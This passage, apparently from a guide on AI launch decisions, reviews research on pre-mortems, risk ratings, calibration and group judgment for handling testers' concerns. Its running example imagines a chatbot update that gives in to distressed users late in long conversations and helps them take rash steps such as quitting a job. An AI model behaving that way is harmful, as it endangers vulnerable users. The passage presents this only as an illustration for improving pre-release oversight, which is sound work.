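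EFCOG also reports that pre-mortems supplied 313 of the 425 risks (74%) in the projects' risk registers. The other 112 came from later reviews, in which teams went through the project one activity at a time. The comparison favours the pre-mortem because it always came first, when the obvious risks had yet to be listed, and the reviews could add only what it had missed. If the teams had started with the reviews, those might have supplied most of the list. A fair test would have randomly assigned which method each project used first.

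The sessions also seem to have missed major risks. Projects graded 19% of the pre-mortem risks as major, and EFCOG found similar proportions among the 112 risks that the reviews added. If the share was the same, about 21 of those were major risks that nobody had raised in the pre-mortem. EFCOG suggests that the reviewers may have been better informed by then or helped by their guide lists. Either way, a company shouldn't conclude that a danger is absent because no one mentioned it in a pre-mortem. EFCOG doesn't report how many of the listed risks came true, so we can't tell how many were false alarms.

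### Lower confidence and the chance of failure

Several experiments measured confidence rather than the problems people found. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students, working under five conditions, to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. *The premortem* reports that imagining failure reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. The researchers attributed the larger drop both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing on reasons for it.

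*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a smaller experiment that gave 53 students a scenario in which their university, after a possible security breach, told everyone to change their email password within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = 0.024). A second experiment, with 43 students, showed no statistically significant difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group. A tester working alone could therefore probably get some of the effect, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

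Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The students judged plans on paper, so the researchers could not check the new ratings against real outcomes to see whether they were more accurate. In the 2010 study, confidence rose again when the students wrote down solutions, and it rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. A launch team might likewise write "monitor after release" beside a serious concern and feel reassured, even though nobody had tested whether monitoring would catch the problem.

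The exercise also leaves out a number that a launch decision needs. It takes failure for granted, so it can suggest how likely a cause would be if the launch failed, but not how likely the launch is to fail. The probability that the launch fails for a particular reason is:

P(failure from this cause) = P(failure) × P(this cause, given failure)

Suppose a team thinks that a launch has a 5% chance of failing badly, and that if it did, there would be a 20% chance that the model's treatment of upset users was the reason. The probability that the launch fails badly for that reason is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. A manager who hears only the 20% figure would overestimate this risk twentyfold. Because the group assumes during a pre-mortem that the launch has failed, someone has to estimate the chance of failure separately afterwards.

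### Blaming luck

The main evidence against pre-mortems comes from *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), published in the proceedings of the Academy of Management. It reports a pilot and three preregistered studies, with 2,345 online participants in total. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. In the three studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and 615 set themselves a health goal.

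The participants set a prediction or goal. Some then imagined that it had failed and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others did the same for a success or for an outcome that the instructions did not describe as good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then act, for instance by doing more research or changing their prediction.

Imagining failure lowered people's confidence, as in the earlier experiments. But it also led them to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort, which psychologists call a self-serving attribution bias. The researchers found no difference between the groups in whether people took action to improve their results.

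Luck affects sports results, so some of this blame may have been accurate. But luck can't explain the whole difference, because people who imagined success were predicting the same kinds of events and relied less on outside causes. The studies tested individuals, so they don't show whether colleagues on a team would correct one another's excuses or all prefer the same one.

If the bias carries over to AI companies, the people who trained a model would be most likely to show it, perhaps by blaming the failed launch on hostile journalists or on users who provoked the model. Testers who did not build the model have less reason to protect it, which is an argument for including them in the session. When someone offers an outside cause, the facilitator could also ask what the company had seen before the launch and could have changed. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this remedy.

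The finding about action is more worrying for a launch decision. It seems to conflict with the cadets' results, but the cadets had to carry out their plans immediately, in teams, and poor planning soon caused them trouble. We don't know which situation a launch team resembles more. That may depend on whether the team can still realistically delay the launch when it meets.

### Holding one before a launch

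Lovallo says that companies hold pre-mortems after they have decided to proceed, to reduce risks rather than to change the decision. He thinks this improves people's incentives, presumably because critics are no longer threatening the project. A pre-mortem of this kind would help a company launch more carefully, but it couldn't inform the decision whether to launch.

A company that wants such evidence has to hold the pre-mortem before the decision, preferably well before. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that people near a deadline tend to avoid hard truths and necessary corrections. But testers can't examine a model until it is nearly finished. One compromise is to hold a first session when the team plans the update and a second as soon as testers have used a working version.

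*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a pre-mortem in its instructions to language models that make forecasts, but doesn't test whether the pre-mortem works. The model must imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong and explain how it could have been too high, then how it could have been too low. A launch team could similarly imagine first that the company launched and harmed people, then that it delayed a good update over a false alarm. The second exercise would give people who favour the launch something to write about, and might keep the session from becoming a contest to find the worst disaster. McKinsey Quarterly reports seeing teams compete to raise the most worrisome issue, but treats this as a benefit.

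### What becomes of the list

Pre-mortems tend to produce long lists, in which a serious warning is easy to overlook. At Savannah River, teams spent an average of three and a half minutes identifying, checking and recording each risk, which is enough time to write a short phrase but too little to reconstruct a conversation with a model.

Many of the risks raised in these sessions never reach a risk register. Project sessions there produced 34 risks on average. If the 425 risks in the registers came from the 19 projects that had graded theirs, those projects' sessions would have produced about 646 risks, of which 313 reached a register. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or trivial, but EFCOG does not explain the difference.

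Teams often shorten their lists by voting. Savannah River gives each person an equal number of sticky notes, say three, to place on the risks that concern them most. *Stakeholder Perspectives on National Implementation of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* describes a pre-mortem from late 2024 in which a group cut its list to the five most critical risks, then used dot votes and discussion to choose priorities and solutions. Such votes favour problems that many people already recognise. If only one tester has seen a behaviour, it may get only one vote, however serious it is, because the others know it only from a short phrase on the list.

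Merging similar items also discards how many people raised each one. In *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)*, five participants wrote their reasons for failure in separate tabs of a shared spreadsheet, then read one another's and added to them. The researchers combined duplicates into a single list of unique ideas. McDermott's rule of accepting only new answers has much the same effect. If three testers independently wrote that the model seemed too agreeable, the board would show only one item, even though their agreement would be worth knowing. A facilitator can preserve this information by counting how many sheets mention each concern before anyone reads aloud.

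*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) recommends the exercise for national security planning. Miller's team used it in a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts and always learned something new. But they held their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group, and wrote nothing down. They feared that internal opponents would use the results to attack a plan, that the press or Congress would hear of them, and that participants would water the plan down in a futile attempt to remove every risk.

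AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy, and people may well speak more freely when nobody is taking notes. But an unrecorded warning reaches the people who approve the launch only if somebody remembers it and chooses to pass it on. The tester also can't show later what they said or ask for an answer. A company could keep the discussion private and still record any concern a participant wants to put forward.

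### The example warning in a pre-mortem

After the interview, the tester in the example can say that the new version gives in to some distressed users late in long conversations. A manager from another product then runs a pre-mortem with eight people at the company. She tells them that six months have passed and the company has withdrawn the update and publicly apologised.

In the silent period the tester writes, "It helped upset people do rash things once they had pushed for long enough." An engineer writes that the A/B test could not have revealed a problem in long conversations, because most of its conversations ended within ten turns. When they read their items aloud, the group realises it can learn very little from the favourable A/B result about the behaviour the tester saw. The interview could not have established this, because the tester did not know how long the conversations in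 the A/B test were.

By the end, the board has 31 items. The facilitator has shortened the tester's to "bad advice to upset users", and the engineer's is on another sheet as "A/B test too short". Each person has three votes. Slow replies, which everyone has noticed, get eight of the 24 votes, and the tester's item gets two. Someone has written "monitor complaints" next to the tester's item.

The board now shows a possible harm and roughly who might suffer it. It omits the twentieth turn, the three conversations out of 40, and the comparison with the old version that would have changed the tester's mind. It also doesn't show that the tester saw the behaviour happen, so a manager reading the board would have no reason to treat "Bad advice to upset users" differently from the items that people imagined a few minutes earlier.

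The facilitator could prevent much of this by asking everyone to mark each item "seen" or "imagined". She would then keep every "seen" item out of the vote, attach the relevant logs, and put the engineer's point about the A/B test beside the tester's. The people who approve the launch would receive the observation, the conditions it was made under, the possible harm and a reason to discount the favourable metric. They still wouldn't know how likely the harm was, or how sure the tester felt.

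If the tester had not been interviewed before the session, they would probably have written only "it handled upset users badly" on the sheet. The exercise would have allowed them to say so, but nobody there would have opened the log to find out what happened at turn 23.

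## Severity, likelihood and confidence ratings

In the example, the people who approve the launch still don't know how bad or how probable the harm would be. A tester can tell them by rating severity, likelihood and confidence. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the concern is real. Likelihood is the probability either that the concern is real or that somebody comes to harm, and the tester has to say which. Confidence is how much evidence supports the stated likelihood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) points out that most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in that figure. A tester who has seen one strange reply might also say 50%, but with very little confidence.

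A single "concern score" combines severity, likelihood and confidence in a way that hides the differences between them. Suppose testers rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A 5% chance that the model encourages suicide scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a 90% chance that it uses too many bullet points scores 1 × 5 = 5. A manager who sees only the scores can't tell that the first concern calls for more testing before the launch and the second can wait for the next update. The manager also can't tell whether the 5% estimate came from two conversations or from 2,000. Another day of testing could change the estimate a great deal in the first case, but hardly at all in the second.

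Multiplying the ratings is also unsound. The numbers 1 to 5 are only ranks, so a harm at level 5 may be thousands of times worse than one at level 1. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists arithmetic on such ranks among 24 problems with this kind of rating.

### Severity scales and how far raters agree

An anchored scale describes what each level means, so that raters don't have to invent their own idea of a "3". One well-known example comes from usability testing, in which evaluators look for faults that make software hard to use. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, grades problems from 0 to 4:

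- 0: not a usability problem at all;
- 1: cosmetic, to fix only if there is time to spare;
- 2: minor, with low priority;
- 3: major, with high priority;
- 4: a catastrophe, which the team must fix before release.

Two features of this scale would cause trouble in a launch decision. Nielsen's severity includes how often a problem occurs, so a rating already contains some likelihood. His anchors also describe what the team should do rather than what happens to the user, so a tester who picks 4 is in effect voting against the launch. A tester who doesn't want to go that far may pick 3 for a harm that deserves a 4.

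A company could define each severity level only by the harm. Level 1 might be an annoyance, level 2 a loss of time or money that the user can recover, level 3 a loss that is hard to reverse, such as a job or savings, and level 4 death or lasting injury. The tester would then rate the harm, and managers would decide what action it justifies.

Even trained raters often disagree. In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed 11 studies in which several people had evaluated the same system by the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Agreement here is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one of them found. If two evaluators each list ten problems and four appear on both lists, they have found 16 different problems in total, and their agreement is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%.

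The range describes only whether evaluators found the same problems, but Hertzum and Jacobsen report that evaluators also differ in their severity ratings. Neither experience nor a strict procedure removed the disagreement.

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) studied severity judgments directly in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*. Four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped test sessions and found 93 problems between them. All four found 20% of the problems, while 46% were found by only one. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe of the 93, and no problem appeared on all four lists. Limiting the lists to ten probably exaggerates the disagreement, because two people who both think a problem is serious may rank it ninth and twelfth. But reviewers face the same kind of forced choice in the sticky-note votes that follow some pre-mortems.

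Severe problems were somewhat easier to find. A companion paper, *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, reports that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. If chatbot testing is similar, a company that dismissed serious concerns because only one tester had raised them would be making a mistake fairly often. Agreement among chatbot testers may be even lower, because they often choose their own topics and play different users. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts average agreement at about 17% when researchers control little about the evaluation.

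Some of the disagreement may come from how problems are counted. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* found that only one of the studies it compared had defined when two descriptions refer to the same problem. If one tester writes that the model "went soft" and another that it "caved in", someone has to decide whether they reported one problem or two.

Hertzum and Jacobsen trace the evaluator effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Anchors should help with the criteria but can't help with the other two. Hertzum and Jacobsen consider the effect impossible to eliminate, and the simplest remedy they offer is to use several evaluators.

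### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a table with one along each side and a priority, often a colour, in each cell. It is quick to fill in and easy to read. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of these tables and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%).

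One reason is range compression, which means that very different risks get the same rating. Suppose a cell covers concerns that have a 1–10% likelihood of being real and would harm 1,000 to 10,000 people if they were. The expected number of people harmed is the likelihood multiplied by the number affected:

lowest: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 people

highest: 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 people

Two concerns in this cell would have the same colour even if one was a hundred times worse than the other.

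A smaller risk can also get a higher rating. A 9% likelihood of harming 9,000 people gives an expected 810 people harmed and falls in the cell just described. An 11% likelihood of harming 1,100 people gives only 121 but falls in the next likelihood band up. A team that started with the highest-rated concerns would deal with the second one first, although its expected harm is about a seventh as large.

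Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be less likely. For example, suppose a matrix has two levels each for likelihood and severity. Severity runs from 0 to 100, and "high" means above 50 for severity and above 50% for likelihood. A concern is rated medium if one of the two is high and low if neither is.

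| Concern | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replies | 65% | 10 | Medium | 6.5 |
| Bad advice to upset users | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
| Leak of private data | 10% | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |

The concern with the largest expected harm gets the lowest rating because its severity and likelihood are both moderate. Concerns still open shortly before a launch may often follow this pattern, since the team will probably have fixed most problems that were both common and serious.

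Raters also introduce errors. Cox notes that severity categories can't be objective when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, describes a review of 30 petroleum-industry papers that recommended risk matrices. The review lists centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the matrices' known faults. An unsure tester may choose the middle cell because it seems the least embarrassing.

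Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, while Cox advises using them cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind each rating. Cox's advice seems enough for a short list of launch concerns. The figure of less than 10% applies to random pairs of hazards, and a team doesn't need fine resolution to rank a risk of suicide above a formatting fault. The harm comes from discarding the estimates once someone has coloured the cell. If the team writes the estimates in the cell, such as "9%, 9,000 people", a manager can redo the comparison.

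### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but their written report said only that it had "a fair chance", by which its author meant "not too good". As Friedman and colleagues relate, Kennedy took the phrase to mean the odds were favourable. Similarly, when an analyst writes "high confidence", a reader cannot reliably tell whether the analyst means nearer 70% or 90%.

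American intelligence agencies now have a standard, known as ICD 203, that attaches numbers to such words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows these terms for likelihood:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
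| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The table works only if readers have it in front of them. Without it, a manager may read "likely" as 90%, or as barely more than half. The table also has no term for anything below 1%, which is fine for judging whether a concern is real but not for estimating how often a model harms someone. A failure in one conversation in 10,000 can still affect many people if the model has millions of users.

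ODNI treats confidence separately from likelihood. An analyst's confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A tester following this rule might write: "The update has probably made the model more likely to give in to upset users. Our confidence is low, because only one tester saw it, in three conversations." ODNI's standard also asks analysts, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change their judgment, and testers could do the same.

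The separation has worked poorly in practice. The National Intelligence University, part of the American intelligence community, criticised it in a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024. The first version of the standard, from 2007, did not define confidence levels, so the agencies disagreed about the criteria and seemed to default to "moderate" in most of their reports. Senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what the levels meant, and the confusion continued after the 2015 rule put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

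An American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election included a guide to the approved likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments, according to Friedman and colleagues. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader could easily conclude that the NSA thought the claim less probable, when it might have thought it equally probable but based that judgment on weaker evidence.

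Likelihood and confidence are harder to separate because they also depend on each other. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who writes that one invented country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. This makes no sense, because someone with so little evidence has no basis for near certainty. Almost any level of confidence is compatible with a likelihood of 50% or 60%, but low confidence isn't compatible with 97%. If a tester reports that combination, the interviewer should ask about it before passing the ratings on.

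A launch team could state the evidence itself instead of rating confidence as "high", "moderate" or "low". For example, "three conversations, one tester, old version not yet tried" takes up little more room than "low confidence" and gives a manager some idea of what another day's work could add.

### Scoring a probability

Probabilities are useful only if they are related to what happens. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the concerns prove real. A tester is well calibrated if about 70% of the concerns they rate at 70% prove real, and about 20% of those they rate at 20%. A single case can't show whether a tester is well calibrated, because about three in ten concerns rated at 70% should prove unfounded.

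The Brier score measures the accuracy of testers' probability estimates. It is the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the concern was real and 0 if it wasn't, so lower is better. A tester who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the concern is real and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it isn't.

Suppose a tester raises ten concerns and seven prove real. If the tester said 70% each time, the score is:

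(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21

If the tester said 90% each time, it is:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would also score 0.25. The tester who said 90% was right much more often than not, but lost the benefit through overconfidence.

A tester who said 70% for all ten concerns would be well calibrated, since seven were real, but wouldn't help a manager choose between them. A tester who said 95% for the seven real concerns and 10% for the other three would score about 0.005. Researchers call the ability to tell true statements from false ones discrimination, and it is the part of a tester's skill that a company would most want to keep.

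### What rounding loses

The Brier score can measure how much accuracy a forecast loses when a broad category replaces its number. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting international politics. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much worse the scores became. They used three bands to represent low, moderate and high, and two to represent phrases such as "we believe", which indicate only that the writer thinks a statement is more likely true than false.

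| Forecasters | Seven bands of ICD 203 | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lose the most, because they can draw finer distinctions than the bands allow. The enormous percentages in the last row can mislead, though, because superforecasters' Brier scores were so low to begin with that even a small increase is proportionally large. If someone forecasts 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Moving the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest third, raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as high but still good.

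For a launch decision, the change from 2% to 16.7% may matter more than the score indicates. It multiplies the expected harm by about eight, and managers most need to know about such a difference when the harm is severe but unlikely.

The forecasters all gave numbers, which the researchers later rounded, so the study didn't test how people use or interpret words for likelihood. The forecasts also concerned political events and were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Within those limits, the results suggest that a company loses little accuracy by letting ordinary testers choose among seven defined terms, but a good deal by offering them only low, medium and high.

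### Overconfidence, training and feedback

Testers may have little accuracy to lose if their probabilities are already badly calibrated. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official considered 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Only 57% of the statements they rated at 90% were true. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

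The officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they were so overconfident that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

Friedman then tested a brief remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, a random group of officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been, with a graph of the results. Their mean score was 0.274, better than the control group's 0.291. The difference was statistically significant and came almost entirely from greater caution. But the trained group still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

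A study of chess players gives reason to doubt that feedback would correct testers' overconfidence. Tournament players get the kind of feedback that testers lack, because each has a public Elo rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, players claimed to be 89 points better than their rating, which means they expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. Some may have been improving faster than their rating showed, but only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached their claimed level a year later.

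The chess players judged their own skill, which people have reasons of pride to overrate, while the officials judged facts about the world. Friedman also told the officials that they were overconfident, and chess ratings give players no such feedback. A tester might learn to write 60% instead of 90% and still believe that they were the best tester in the company. Still, the chess study makes it hard to argue that experience and a running score are enough to cure overconfidence. Top-rated players were well calibrated, but the survey can't show whether accurate self-knowledge helped them become strong or being strong left them less room to exaggerate.

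Feedback can make people less confident in their correct judgments. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 doctors in training diagnosed 12 cases, and about half of them received feedback. It didn't improve their overall calibration. The doctors who received it were less confident in their correct diagnoses and no more realistic about their wrong ones. If a company gave testers such feedback, they might become more hesitant without becoming more accurate, and some correct warnings would carry less weight.

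A company needs its own testers' track records before its managers adjust any confidence ratings. Friedman advises officials to do something close to reading every 90% as 60%, both in their own judgments and in other people's. However, he also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in considered professional work rather than in a quick survey. Those analysts were systematically underconfident, so reducing their figures would have made them less accurate.

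Friedman found another bias that is easier to deal with. He asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true and asked others about its opposite. One statement, for example, was that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions they came to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. A tester who is asked only "how likely is it that the update caused this?" will probably answer too high. Asking the tester to divide 100% among several explanations should reduce the error.

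### Whether anyone can check a tester's calibration

A company that wants its own records soon runs short of cases. Suppose a tester has rated 20 warnings at 70%, and that 70% is in fact how often such warnings are right. The share that prove real will vary by chance, with a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.10

Suppose a tester rates 20 warnings as 70% likely to be real. Even if that rating is accurate, the share that prove real could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%, about two standard errors either way. If only 11 prove real, the company can't tell whether the tester is overconfident or was unlucky. Halving the standard error to five percentage points would take 84 warnings at the same rating. A tester who made ten a year would need more than eight years, during which the company would have replaced its models many times. Several warnings about one model also tend to be right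 or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent warnings.

The company's own decisions then remove cases from the record. If it blocks a launch because of a warning, nobody finds out whether the model would have hurt users. Suppose 14 of the tester's 20 warnings are correct, as a 70% rating implies. Managers act on the 12 that seem most convincing, ten of which are correct, and release the model despite the other eight, four of which are correct. The record shows a tester who said 70% and was right half the time, because it omits the warnings managers acted on, which were correct more often.

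A company can partly avoid both problems by scoring predictions about what the model does rather than whether it harms people. For example, someone can check the prediction "In 100 long conversations with upset users, the new version will give in more often than the old one" within days, whether or not the launch goes ahead. Predictions have to be this precise to be scored. The organisers of the forecasting tournament required every question to be clear enough for judges to record an outcome, which would exclude a comment like "it feels off".

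Testers could get much more practice by answering questions about older models whose behaviour the company has already measured. Ten testers answering 40 questions each would produce 400 judgments in an afternoon. Friedman needed only about 20 minutes per group to run the survey, process the answers and return individual results. He also found that officials showed similar biases when judging current facts and when making forecasts, so a quiz about known behaviour may give some indication of how testers judge a new model.

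None of these studies tested people who examine AI models. Their results suggest that a company could measure, and perhaps improve, how well testers predict a model's behaviour, at least if it keeps reminding them to be cautious. The company probably can't calibrate their predictions of harm, because it so rarely learns whether one was right. On a form, a 70% likelihood that somebody gets hurt looks as precise as a 70% likelihood that the model gives in under pressure, even though testers are likely to have a track record only for the second kind of prediction.

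### Rating the example warning

The tester in the example now rates the concern that the new version gives in to upset users late in long conversations. On the four-level scale suggested earlier, the tester picks 3 for severity, because a person who resigns in anger may not get the job back.

The tester first puts the likelihood that the update caused the behaviour at 70%. The interviewer then asks the tester to divide 100% among three explanations. The tester gives 55% to the update, 30% to the old version doing the same thing, and 15% to the tester's own way of writing, which may have led the model on. The likelihood that the concern is real is now 55%, at the bottom of the range that ICD 203 calls "likely".

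Confidence is low because there is little evidence. The interviewer counted only six long conversations with an upset user, and the model gave in during three of them. Even if those six were a random sample, which they weren't, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Nobody has yet tried the same conversations on the old version.

A manager asks how many people might be harmed. Suppose that users have 20,000 such conversations a week, that the new version gives in during half of them, that the old version almost never does, and that one user in 1,000 then takes a rash step they would otherwise have avoided. If the concern is real, the number harmed each week is:

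20,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 10 people

Multiplying by the 55% likelihood gives an expected 5.5 people a week. But the "one in 1,000" is a guess. At one in 100 the result would be 55 people a week, and at one in 10,000 it would be about one person every two weeks. The calculation is still useful because it shows the manager that the result depends mostly on how users respond to the model, which the manager can't learn from the tester.

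The form that reaches the launch meeting reads "severity 3, likelihood 55%, confidence low". For the first time, managers can see how bad the tester thinks the harm would be and how sure the tester is. The form leaves out what the model did, the conditions under which it did it, the engineer's point about the A/B test, and the result that would change the tester's mind. A warning that the model sometimes deletes a user's files could get the same three ratings, so an engineer who had only the form wouldn't know which of the two problems to look for.

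## Combining the judgments of several reviewers

Evaluators who examine the same product tend to find different faults, so a company has good reason to ask more than one reviewer about a concern. It then has to combine their answers, and if only one reviewer has seen the model misbehave, discussing or averaging the answers can obscure that person's warning.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group's members together know enough to find the best option, but each member's own information favors a worse one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave this problem to 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attributes that other students had rated as good, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad ones.

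In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In the rest, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The group could reconstruct A's full profile by talking, and the researchers had told everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion didn't correct the bias. Where the handouts favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that chose A each had at least two members who preferred it from the start.

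Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. A fact that four people know has four chances to come up. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of hearing a fact they all know and a 30% chance of hearing a fact only one of them knows. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer.

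A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies from 25 years, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, found the same pattern. Groups talked far more about what everyone knew than about what one member knew, and those facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Mentioning a fact only one member knows doesn't always help, because people judge new information partly by how well it fits their existing preference.

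A tester who has watched a model help someone resign in anger is probably more eager to mention it than a student is to mention a candidate's views on dormitory rules. But everyone at a launch meeting has read the A/B result and only the tester has read the log, so the A/B result will come up repeatedly and seem better established with each person who cites it.

The way a company words the question may help reviewers combine what they know. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, while others believed they could only make a judgment. When individual members held the critical clues, the groups that thought they could solve the case did so more often. A company could ask reviewers whether the new version gives in more often than the old one, which somebody can find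 out, before asking for a judgment on whether to launch.

A devil's advocate may also help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used one made better decisions than groups that talked freely, which is evidence against Lovallo's view that arguing against one's own beliefs is ineffective. Those with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, and similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

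### What an average leaves out

A company could avoid the discussion by collecting private estimates and averaging them. Suppose five reviewers estimate the likelihood that a concern is real. Four say 5% and one says 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is:

(4 × 5% + 60%) ÷ 5 = 16%

Forecasters sometimes average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the fifth root. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 5% becomes 0.0526 and 60% becomes 1.5:

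(0.0526⁴ × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.103

0.103 ÷ (1 + 0.103) = 9%

A manager could defend 5%, 9% or 16% as the combined estimate, but none of these figures shows that one reviewer saw something the others did not. For example, the median would still be 5% if the fifth reviewer had said 99%, and the mean would still be 16% if all five had said 16%.

The right answer depends on why the other four said 5%. Perhaps all five started at 5%, and then one found evidence that raised the odds from 0.0526 to 1.5, a likelihood ratio of about 28. If the other four had seen that evidence and read it the same way, they would also have said 60%, so the best combined estimate is 60%, far above all three averages. But perhaps the four had repeated the tester's conversations and found nothing. Then the 60% leaves out most of the evidence, and the true probability may be close to 5% or lower. The five numbers are identical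 in both cases, so a manager can't distinguish them with any formula that uses only the numbers.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Several formal procedures are designed to draw out what individuals know without letting senior or talkative people dominate. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues identify five for healthcare decisions, including a modified Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical method.

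Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military forecasting. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions. The experts answer privately and aren't told who gave which answer. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. In some versions, anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half has to explain why.

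Anonymity allows a junior tester to disagree with a director, but a purely statistical summary still puts pressure on the person with the unusual answer. If one tester says 60% and most colleagues say 5%, the summary shows the disagreement but not what the tester saw or whether any of the colleagues looked. If the tester moves to 20% in the next round, the panel appears to be converging although nobody has learned anything about the model.

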